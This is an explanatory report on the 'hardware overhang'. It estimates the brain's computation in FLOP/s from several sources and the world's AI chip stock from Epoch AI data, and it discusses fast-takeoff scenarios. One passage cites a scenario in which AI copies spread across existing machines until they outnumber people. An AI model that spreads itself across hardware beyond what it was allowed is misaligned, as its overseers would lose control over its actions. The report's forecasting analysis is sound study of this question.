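# How many human-brain equivalents the world's AI chips could run, and what would follow from an algorithm as efficient as the brain

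## What the question asks and where it came from

Some people who study AI's future think the world may own enough computer chips to run a huge population of human-level AI systems before anyone knows how to write the software for even one. They call this a hardware overhang. If they are right, whoever finds that software could quickly start millions of copies, because the chips would already be in data centres. To estimate the number of copies, they divide the capacity of the world's AI chips by the computation that one human brain performs. Whether the discovery would then transform the world within months is a harder question, and people who accept the calculation disagree sharply about it.

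### The units

Engineers measure computing capacity for AI in FLOP/s. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on non-whole numbers, such as multiplying 0.37 by 2.1, and FLOP/s is the number a machine completes each second. Modern AI systems consist almost entirely of such multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time. Companies therefore run AI on accelerators, which are chips for parallel arithmetic such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Nvidia's widely used H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s when each number takes up 16 bits. Other chips are measured against it, so one that is twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. The compute stock is the total capacity of all the accelerators in existence.

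AI systems need this capacity for training, the computation that produces the system, and for inference, the computation that runs it afterwards. A developer trains a system once and can then copy it freely, so each running copy, or instance, requires only its own inference.

Hardware and software can advance at different speeds. Factories produce chips at a fairly predictable rate, and customers buy them for whatever programs are useful at the time, but new algorithms are harder to predict because they depend on someone thinking of them. Accelerators are programmable, so chips bought to run today's chatbots could later run a better algorithm with little more than a change of code.

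### The calculation

In its simplest form the estimate is one line:

instances = compute stock ÷ computation per brain

Suppose, in round numbers, that the world's AI chips have a total capacity of 10^22 FLOP/s and that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s. With the right software, the chips could then run 10^7, or ten million, instances thinking at human speed. One brain-equivalent is the capacity that would be enough, given that software, to do what one human brain does. In this example it is about the capacity of one H100, so the number of brain-equivalents is the number of H100-equivalents in the world.

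"The right software" here means a hypothetical algorithm that uses the brain's learning principles and matches its efficiency. The division assumes that every chip runs this algorithm and that arithmetic is the only constraint, although each instance also needs memory. The result is as uncertain as its inputs, so the estimate of ten million falls to one million if a brain does 10^16 FLOP/s and rises to a hundred million if it does 10^14.

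### Moravec against McCarthy

The habit of rating brains and computers on one scale owes much to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who studied in the 1970s under John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated the computing power of human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images a second. He reckoned that the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average from each point. Human vision would therefore perform 10,000 such operations a second on million-pixel images. The PDP-10, a standard machine in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one, so it was 1.6 million times slower. Moravec blamed this gap for much of AI's disappointing progress. He thought that with more power, researchers could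 test rival methods that were impractical on slow machines and use the results to find better ones.

McCarthy (1976) answered the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 would take 160,000 seconds, about two days, to process a single image fully, and Moravec had already used several times that much machine time. McCarthy argued that if speed were all that was missing, Moravec could have run the program slowly and shown the result.

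That is a strong reply to anyone who claims to have the program already. It is weaker against Moravec's point about discovery, since a researcher who waits two days for every trial will not make many, and McCarthy allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase. McCarthy's view implies an enormous overhang, though neither man spoke of one. If the machines of 1976 were sufficient, then every computer since has added capacity that the right program could use at once. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) remembered McCarthy joking that the missing theory would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

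Moravec himself took the opposite view, that AI would arrive as soon as the hardware did. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) replaced the optic-nerve estimate with one based on the retina. The retina makes about a million edge or motion detections ten times a second, and robot vision programs of the time used about 100 instructions for each, which comes to 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put its computing power at 10^14 instructions a second. (These are general computer instructions, not FLOP, but the difference hardly matters for such a rough comparison.) He expected home computers to have that power before 2030. His estimates had risen from 10^12 to 10^13 and then 10^14 as he changed his method. For a stock of chips that can do 10^22 FLOP a second, that change alone would cut the number of brain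 equivalents from ten billion to a hundred million.

### Shulman and Sandberg

In 2010 Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford used the old disagreement to forecast what would follow the first human-level AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* considers an argument from Moravec and others that computers more powerful than a brain will become inexpensive within several decades, that software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades of that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

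Critics attack the step from cheap hardware to working software, and Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised their case. He found the link between the two weak in many domains, though real in some, such as chess and computer vision. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable leap in machine intelligence. He suspected that AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that take time, and that more staff would speed up neither, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

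The forecast depends on whether hardware or software is holding back human-level AI. If it is hardware, the first human-level AI will need roughly the biggest machine its makers can afford. They will have little capacity left for copies, and the AI population will grow only as fast as people build more computers. If it is software, hardware will pass the human level and keep improving until someone finds the right algorithm. There will then be room for many copies, or for faster or larger versions, straight away. Sandberg called this "hardware overhang". He concluded that human-level AI would arrive gradually if it came early and abruptly if it came late, and that a late but smooth arrival was hard to argue for coherently.

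One weakness of the argument is that it assumes human-level software will arrive all at once. If partial successes come first, each will use chips and do some of the work, so the transition can be smooth even if human-level software arrives late. The argument is also in tension with itself, because the overhang builds up only if extra researchers do little to speed up insight, while the explosion afterwards needs millions of extra AI researchers to speed it up a great deal. Running instances faster instead of running more of them partly resolves this, since a faster mind gets through a chain of dependent thoughts sooner, but it still has to wait for its experiments.

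Anna Salamon, also of the Singularity Institute, put speed first. Salamon (2011) argued that if software is the bottleneck, then by the time somebody designs it there may be hardware to run AIs at far more than human speed, and that the software can also be copied. In the round numbers above, the same chips could run ten million instances at human speed or a hundred thousand at a hundred times that speed, provided that the algorithm can spread its work over many chips. Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon used the term "computing overhang" in a 2012 paper, which described a scenario in which copies spread across existing machines until AIs outnumbered people. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, eight billion instances would need 8×10^24 FLOP/s, eight hundred times the illustrative stock.

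### Bostrom's version and two early objections

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much wider readership in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group, sets out his model: a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). An overhang matters because it lowers recalcitrance. Giving an AI ten times the hardware is much faster if the chips already exist and only need new code than if someone has to build them.

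One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion found this unconvincing, arguing that overhangs of hardware, and of existing content for an AI to learn from, had probably run out already and were one-off events in any case. The participant was right that they are one-off events, which is important because filling the existing chips raises the number of instances only once. After that, the number grows only as fast as factories make more chips. An overhang can therefore start a fast takeoff but cannot sustain one without some further feedback. Whether the hardware overhang has run out depends on the algorithm. Chips that today's software fills completely could still have room for a vast number of instances of a far more efficient algorithm.

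*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that any AI showing promise would already be running near the limit of available hardware, since its developers would otherwise be forgoing profit. That seems fair for a system whose promise is plain to everybody, but it applies less to an approach that looks unimpressive until shortly before it works. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects AI eventually to follow the brain's learning principles, points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on giant ones, so a start-up or a university group could be the first to find such an algorithm.

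Byrnes has since proposed probably the boldest current version of the idea. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that one consumer gaming GPU could both train and run a human-level AI, and he expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions of such AIs.

### Two meanings of overhang

Writers use "overhang" for two situations that are easy to confuse. In one, the chips exist but the algorithm has not been discovered, and nobody is holding back progress. The size of this overhang is the number of instances the chips could run once the algorithm is found, and the surprise would come mostly at inference, as copies multiply.

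In the other sense, people know how to build a stronger system but do not build it, perhaps because of a law, an agreed pause or a shortage of funds, while chips and money keep piling up. The overhang is then the gap between the largest training run anyone has done and the largest anyone could do. If the largest affordable run triples in size every year, a three-year halt leaves room for a 27-fold jump when it ends. Many arguments about pausing AI concern this kind of overhang, whereas the case for building AI sooner to keep the overhang small often assumes the first kind, in which the chips exist before the algorithm does.

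A mild pile-up of computing power occurred between 1960 and 1990. By Moravec's account, general computer power grew a hundred-thousand-fold in that time, while individual AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second because budgets shrank and laboratories bought cheaper machines. The power behind each program then doubled yearly, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998, and programs improved at reading text, recognising speech and driving over most of a decade. The catch-up took years because laboratories still had to buy the machines, so it is a poor guide to what would happen with an algorithm that could run on chips already in place.

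### From a count to a fast takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Most of the present dispute falls within his moderate category, so this report splits that category, calling a takeoff fast if it lasts months or less and gradual if it lasts years.

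A large count implies a fast takeoff only if five further claims are also true, and a person can accept the count while rejecting any of them.

1. An algorithm close to the brain's efficiency is possible on real chips, with their limits on memory as well as arithmetic.
2. It arrives suddenly. If weaker versions come first and spread for years, the same millions of instances appear gradually, and much of the world adjusts as they do.
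3. Somebody can put it on a large share of the existing chips quickly, even though those chips belong to many owners and are busy with other work.
4. Millions of instances produce a correspondingly large amount of effective AI labour, meaning the work that a given number of human workers would do. Tasks that wait on laboratories, factories or customers may not go much faster.
5. That labour makes AI itself better, quickly enough to keep the process going after the spare chips are full. The research group Forethought (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from empirical evidence that such a feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. The best objection, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that research needs computation for its experiments as well as minds to plan them, and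 instances that fill every chip leave nothing to experiment on.

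## How much computation one human brain is worth

The computing power of a human brain is harder to estimate than the number of AI chips. Serious estimates run from about 10^13 to 10^21 FLOP/s, so the illustrative stock of 10^22 FLOP/s could run anywhere from ten to a billion human-brain equivalents.

Most of the current argument starts from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, drew on conversations with more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate. He warns that little of the evidence is conclusive.

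### What Carlsmith estimated

Carlsmith wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. This may be more than the minimum needed. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying an old bridge. If the old bridge is brick, the same number of bricks will be enough, though a better design might use fewer. If it is steel, you have to work out how many bricks could replace the steel. The brain is more like the steel bridge, because nothing in it need resemble a floating-point operation.

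Like the simple division, his estimates leave out memory and the speed of moving data, which often hold real chips back.

### Counting spikes through synapses

The brain has around 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the sending cell's fibre to junctions called synapses, where it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell by an amount that depends on the strength, or weight, of the synapse. When the receiving cell's voltage crosses a threshold, it fires a spike of its own.

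Carlsmith's main approach, which he calls the mechanistic method, is to estimate the FLOP needed to model each of these events and add up the estimates. The idea is that processes inside a cell can affect a person's behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets the signals right can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry.

Most counts put the brain's synapses between 10^14 and 10^15. The average firing rate is harder to pin down. Recordings in living brains usually find rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, and they may favour busy cells. On one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings tend to overlook them. Energy is a better guide, because spikes are expensive. Lennie, in a 2003 study that Carlsmith relies on, worked out that the cortex can afford about 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, or 0.94 on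 assumptions that all understate the cost. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith therefore works with 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and he thinks the 100 a second in some older estimates is too high. This gives:

low end: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 10^13 spikes through synapses per second

high end: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second = 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

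In the simplest model, a spike arriving at a synapse adds the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. This takes one FLOP, which can be low-precision because synapses seem to store only a few bits each. Real synapses are more complicated, because the channels that a spike opens take some milliseconds to close, and the exact timing may affect whether the cell fires. Sarpeshkar, an engineer, allowed at least 40 FLOP per spike for this. Carlsmith's high estimate is 100, which leaves a margin for things Sarpeshkar may have missed. With 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second, and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, synaptic transmission takes between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

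This assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that is 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, at least a thousand times the number of spikes. Carlsmith regards the extra work as an engineering problem, because nearly all of it consists of adding zero.

### Firing decisions and learning

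A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. Although the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, a model may have to check every neuron each millisecond, while each neuron fires once a second or less. The checks would then be about as numerous as the spikes arriving at synapses.

The computation needed to decide whether neurons fire depends on how complicated each check is. One FLOP per neuron every 10 milliseconds comes to 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A model by Eugene Izhikevich, which he says can reproduce the known firing patterns of cortical neurons, takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the currents through the cell's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per neuron every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers Hodgkin-Huxley more detailed than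 necessary and uses it as his upper figure, so the range for firing decisions is also 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Several of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted thought it reasonable that learning roughly doubles the computation the brain needs, as the standard way of training does for artificial neural networks. Simple biological rules for strengthening or weakening a synapse take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Slower changes, such as the growth of new connections, are too rare to add much. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the small spines that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Energy use also suggests that learning adds a limited amount of computation, since more than half of the cortex's energy goes on ordinary signalling.

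These arguments are reasonable, but neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, so the factor of two rests largely on an analogy with artificial networks. One model with several interacting variables in each synapse might multiply the computation needed by as much as 30. Carlsmith keeps his overall estimate at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

### Comparing parts of the brain with programs

Carlsmith's functional method extends Moravec's retina calculation to any part of the brain whose job a program can already do. The published estimates of this kind that Carlsmith collected range from 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, started with a simulation of 10,000 neurons from the cerebellum that took 10^8 calculations a second, or 10^4 per neuron, and multiplied by 10^11 neurons to get 10^15. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, used the amount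 of computation that deep-learning systems need to recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was enough to match the brain.

Scaling up from the retina is uncertain because the retina handles the first stage of vision, its signals run almost entirely in one direction, and nobody knows whether tissue deep in the cortex does a similar amount of work for its size. It is also hard to tell whether a program does everything the retina does. Some newer artificial networks predict the spikes of the retina's output cells quite accurately, but they need at least 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. The retina has about a million such cells, so the total would be at least 10^13 FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. With his scaling factor of 100,000, the brain would need at least 10^18 FLOP/s.

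Carlsmith gives the functional estimates less weight than the spike counts, and the estimates from retinal networks even less. That seems right to me, but only for part of the reason he offers. A network that learns to predict a cell's spikes may use far more computation than the retina's work requires.

He does treat estimates based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 is not much too low.

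### The energy limit

Landauer's principle puts an upper limit on the brain's computation. It holds that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits a second. (Sandberg's 2016 limit of 1.6 × 10^22 is higher because he used less than half the energy per bit that the formula gives.) If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most about 10^22 FLOP/s.

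Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this kind of bound, but he does not consider the argument conclusive. Its weak point is the link between bits and FLOP, because a physical process that erases very little information could still take a lot of arithmetic to imitate.

Some people use Landauer's principle to estimate the brain's computation as well as to set an upper limit on it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, argued in a discussion of AI forecasts that evolution would probably have brought neurons within a couple of orders of magnitude of the limit, which would put the brain near 10^20. Byrnes rejects this in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Much of a neuron's energy goes on pumping ions so that a spike can travel along a fibre, which moves a bit from one place to another without computing anything. A typical cortical spike releases 10^10 to 10^11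 kT of heat, but he doubts that each one involves millions of FLOP of unavoidable work.

Measurements support Byrnes here. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that cells and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy for the information they handle. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives roughly 10^14 to 10^17, close to the range from counting spikes. The conversion is crude, but it leaves little support for the idea that the brain works near the physical limit.

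### Communication

Carlsmith's last method starts from the rate of signalling inside the brain. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, estimated that signals cross the brain's connections between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 times a second. Engineers rate supercomputers on a similar measure, how fast they can follow links in a large network. The few machines AI Impacts compared had about 10^12 FLOP/s for every 1.7 × 10^9 links they could follow per second. A brain with the same ratio would be worth 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

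That amounts to counting each signal as about 600 FLOP, six times Carlsmith's high figure. The number comes from how engineers balance supercomputers, and there is no obvious reason it should apply to the brain. Carlsmith did not vet these estimates and mentions them mainly to encourage further work.

### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He found the arguments for lower numbers within his main range somewhat stronger than those for higher ones, but he suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures.

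Some experts started with simple models of neurons that had worked in places and wanted evidence that anything more was necessary. Others started with the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence that a modeller could safely leave any of it out. Because there is so little data on what most neurons are doing, an expert's answer depends largely on which starting point they choose.

### Byrnes's case for 10^14 or less

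Byrnes lowers Carlsmith's spike count. He thinks 10^14 is a much better guess than 10^15 for the number of synapses. He traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and to a calculation that rounds several quantities up and assumes every neuron has the thousands of synapses typical of large cortical cells. He also prefers 0.1 spikes a second per neuron to 1, because the neurons that fire fastest are small and have fewer synapses. His estimate is therefore 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses a second, and he counts one FLOP for each.

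The trimming looks sound. AI Impacts estimates that the brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses. Multiplying that by Lennie's 0.16 spikes a second gives about 3 to 5 × 10^13, which is within Byrnes's range.

The figure of one FLOP is easier to dispute. Byrnes points to a model in which dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, do little more than logical ANDs and ORs, each of which would take less than a FLOP. Two of Carlsmith's experts also thought that modellers could summarise or ignore the slow closing of channels. But Byrnes's estimate leaves out the computation that decides when neurons fire. On Izhikevich's model, which Carlsmith calls a decent default, that alone takes 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times Byrnes's total. To stay under 10^14, a model would have to check its neurons less often or use less computation per check. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open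 Philanthropy, suggested doing this by collecting a neuron's inputs over a stretch of time and calculating all its spikes for that stretch at once.

Byrnes has a more radical answer, which is that a good program would not model neurons at all.

### Simulating a neuron or doing its job

A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which takes its processor a few clock cycles. It can also simulate the chip of a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, as the calculator multiplies them. Both methods give the right answer, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude because it has to keep track of thousands of transistors and wires.

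Byrnes thinks that counting FLOP for every spike overestimates the computation needed, because people who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for silicon. He would lower the estimate by perhaps a factor of 100 for that, a number he says he offers without justification. He lowers it a little more because an AI scientist doesn't need a sense of smell. After these reductions, he considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC could run an AI as good at science as John von Neumann, at human speed, once people had spent a few years improving the algorithm.

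In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz, but a programmer who tried to reproduce it perfectly struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz PC, which has a thousand times the clock speed. Less accurate emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Another emulator, which simulates every transistor of very old games, could not run *Pong*, from 1972, in real time on the fastest computers of 2011.

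The console is good evidence that faithful emulation takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't show that a copy could need far less than the original machine. Even the rough emulators needed about eight times the console's clock speed, plus patches for particular games. The calculator is a better example of a copy needing less, because a laptop has a built-in multiplication circuit that lets it multiply with less computation than the calculator uses. Nobody knows whether AI accelerators have anything that does what a patch of cortex does as directly.

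Biologists know what a few small circuits do. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects, and researchers think its dendrites and cell body carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a program could do directly. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Carlsmith suspects that a program could generate those rhythms without modeling any neurons. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told him that its biology also helps it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models cannot do. A simple program could therefore produce the rhythms but miss other things the circuit does.

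For most other parts of the brain, researchers cannot say what task the neurons perform. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting structure in the data but no meaningful description of how the chip processes information. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A shortage of FLOP/s does not seem to be the main obstacle to building one.

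So Byrnes's lower estimate applies only if someone has already worked out what the neurons are for. The inventor of the hypothetical brain-like algorithm would have done that, but the estimate is a poor guide to how much computation AI built in other ways needs. Similarly, Byrnes's own biggest doubt is that researchers might miss one of the brain's efficiency principles and compensate with more computation.

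He also checks his figure against GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex does the sort of work GPT-3 does, and that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, that tenth uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought. One forward and backward pass through GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10^11, a tenth as much. A commenter on the essay put the figure for GPT-3 nearer 8 × 10^11 and thought the model and the brain roughly equal, given the uncertainty. On either estimate, the brain does not look vastly more efficient than GPT-3, but this rests on the large assumption that one pass through the model is equivalent to one human thought.

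One commenter in the same discussion estimated that a GPU would need about 10^17 FLOP/s to run a network with the brain's wiring, mostly to multiply by zero. A gaming GPU reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, but the brain's wiring is sparse, with most pairs of neurons unconnected. This mismatch is a serious problem for anyone who copies the wiring, but it matters much less if Byrnes is right that programmers can reorganise the computation to suit the chip.

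### The case for 10^20 or more

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that the usual figures are far too low. Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They start from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, multiply by about 1,000 because real neurons are more complex than the units of an artificial network, and multiply by about 100 because neurons compute all the time, not only when they fire. This gives 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. At $2.50 an hour for each H100, that much computation would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023.

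Their factor of 100 rests on a good analogy, that counting only the spikes is like estimating the size of a file by counting only the 1s. This criticism is fair to estimates that leave out the computation for deciding when neurons fire, such as Byrnes's. It is less fair to Carlsmith, who counts that computation separately, at time steps of 10 milliseconds or less, and still estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. A simulation can check frequently whether a neuron should fire without repeating the computation for all its synapses each time.

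The factor of 1,000 comes from an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained artificial networks to predict how a cortical neuron would respond to its inputs. They needed a network of seven layers with 128 channels each, or about 1,000 artificial units for one neuron. Carlsmith calculates that this network performs about 10^7 multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is about what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate. The Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how one interprets this experiment.

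There are several reasons for caution. The network learned to imitate a detailed computer model of a neuron, not to predict laboratory data as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe, so the result is only as realistic as that model. Beniaguev and colleagues call their figure an upper bound and think a smaller network might work. They found that nearly all of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, and when they removed the effects of these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Other researchers had already explained 94% of the variation in a different detailed model with a network of only two layers.

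Carlsmith adds that predicting something can take far more computation than the thing itself performs. Forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but that doesn't mean the hurricane could do the supercomputer's other work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test of whether a living neuron can be taught a task that their network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the high estimates. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

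The shape of dendrites also limits how much computation they can add. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron that sums 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear step, such as a threshold, takes about 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, raises that to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of nonlinear steps cannot exceed the number of inputs, and the total can rise at most about elevenfold. This limit holds for a model that processes every input at every time step. In a model that counts operations on inputs only when they spike, nonlinear steps that run every millisecond could still multiply the total by 100 or more. Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions.

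Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argue that a synapse would not need its hundreds of proteins if it stored only a single number. Some of those proteins may keep the number stable or change it during learning, so the protein count alone is weak evidence of how much arithmetic a synapse does.

Their disagreement with Carlsmith is narrower than it looks from the headline numbers. They estimate how much computation a brain does, and they allow that an AI might need much less. They give an 80% chance that its requirement falls within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction. In the route to affordable human-level AI that they find most plausible, software saves three or four orders of magnitude. That would reduce the requirement from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s down to 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which overlaps the top of Carlsmith's range.

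### What forecasters expected

By early 2023, 108 people on the forecasting website Metaculus had predicted how much computation human-level AI would need five years after its first demonstration. Their median was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound. Byrnes suspected that many of them assumed little progress in algorithms. He also noted that a very large and inefficient language model might pass the question's bar, which was lower than his von Neumann standard. The median is best read as a forecast about the AI systems people will build, which may have little to do with the efficiency of a brain.

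The table sets out the main estimates, from low to high.

| Estimate (FLOP/s) | Author | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 or less | Byrnes | Spikes through synapses, at one FLOP each | Programmers understand what neurons compute and need not model them |
| 10^14 | Moravec | Cost of a program that does the retina's job, scaled up | The rest of the brain works about as hard for its size as the retina |
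| 10^15 | Drexler | Cost of deep-learning systems | Those systems do work comparable to the brain's |
| 10^13 to 10^17; 10^15 probably enough | Carlsmith | Spikes through synapses, firing decisions and learning | Signals between cells carry nearly everything that matters |
| 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | AI Impacts | Communication within the brain | The brain balances signalling and arithmetic as supercomputers do |
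| 3 × 10^17 | Metaculus forecasters, early 2023 | Median of 108 forecasts | Refers to AI five years after its first demonstration |
| 10^20 to 10^21 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^15 to 10^16, multiplied by about 100,000 | The network needed to predict a neuron measures the neuron's work |
| At most about 10^22 | Landauer's principle | Energy limit for a 20-watt brain | Every FLOP erases at least one bit |

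## How much AI computing capacity the world has

By mid-2026, chip makers had sold AI chips with a combined rated capacity of about 32 million H100s, or roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That is three times the illustrative stock of 10^22 FLOP/s. However, some of those chips had not yet been installed, and no chip sustains its rated speed on real work, so the capacity that programs could use was probably close to 10^22 FLOP/s.

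Nearly all the public figures on the world's AI computing capacity come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Chip makers report their revenue but seldom how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI has to estimate the number of chips from revenue.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the total, and Nvidia discloses the most. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing and subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services. It divides the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. In the quarter ending January 2025, for example, Nvidia's revenue from its new Blackwell chips was about $11 billion. At roughly $37,000 each, that is about 300,000 chips.

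Price is the least certain input, since reported prices for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells by October, not counting China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, so Huang's numbers would put the combined capacity of the two generations about 8% higher, a small difference for an estimate of this kind.

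Other companies' chips are harder to count. Google doesn't publish sales of its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which helps produce them, and divides by a price per chip calculated from manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. It is least sure about Amazon. In its January 2026 data, Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but Amazon has since disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026. Some of the difference may be chips that Amazon had not yet installed. Even if the whole difference is an error, it is equivalent to only about 0.7 million H100s, less than 4% of the world total.

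Most of Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates have 90% intervals that span a factor of two, or about 1.5 times in either direction. They are much more precise than estimates of the brain's computing capacity, which span eight orders of magnitude.

### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies by the number of chips sold. A Google TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

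The usual rating of 10^15 FLOP/s for an H100 is for 16-bit numbers, not 8-bit ones. A chip can generally do twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits, so the ratio between two chips is usually the same at either precision. Using 8 bits therefore barely changes the number of H100-equivalents, but it doubles the FLOP/s that each one represents. Twenty million H100-equivalents are 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 4 × 10^22 at 8 bits. The low precision of synapses is a reason to use the 8-bit figure, but the 16-bit figure is the more cautious one to compare with a brain.

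### The total so far

AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total a year earlier was about 6.9 million, based on the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million, but its Nvidia data stopped in October 2025.

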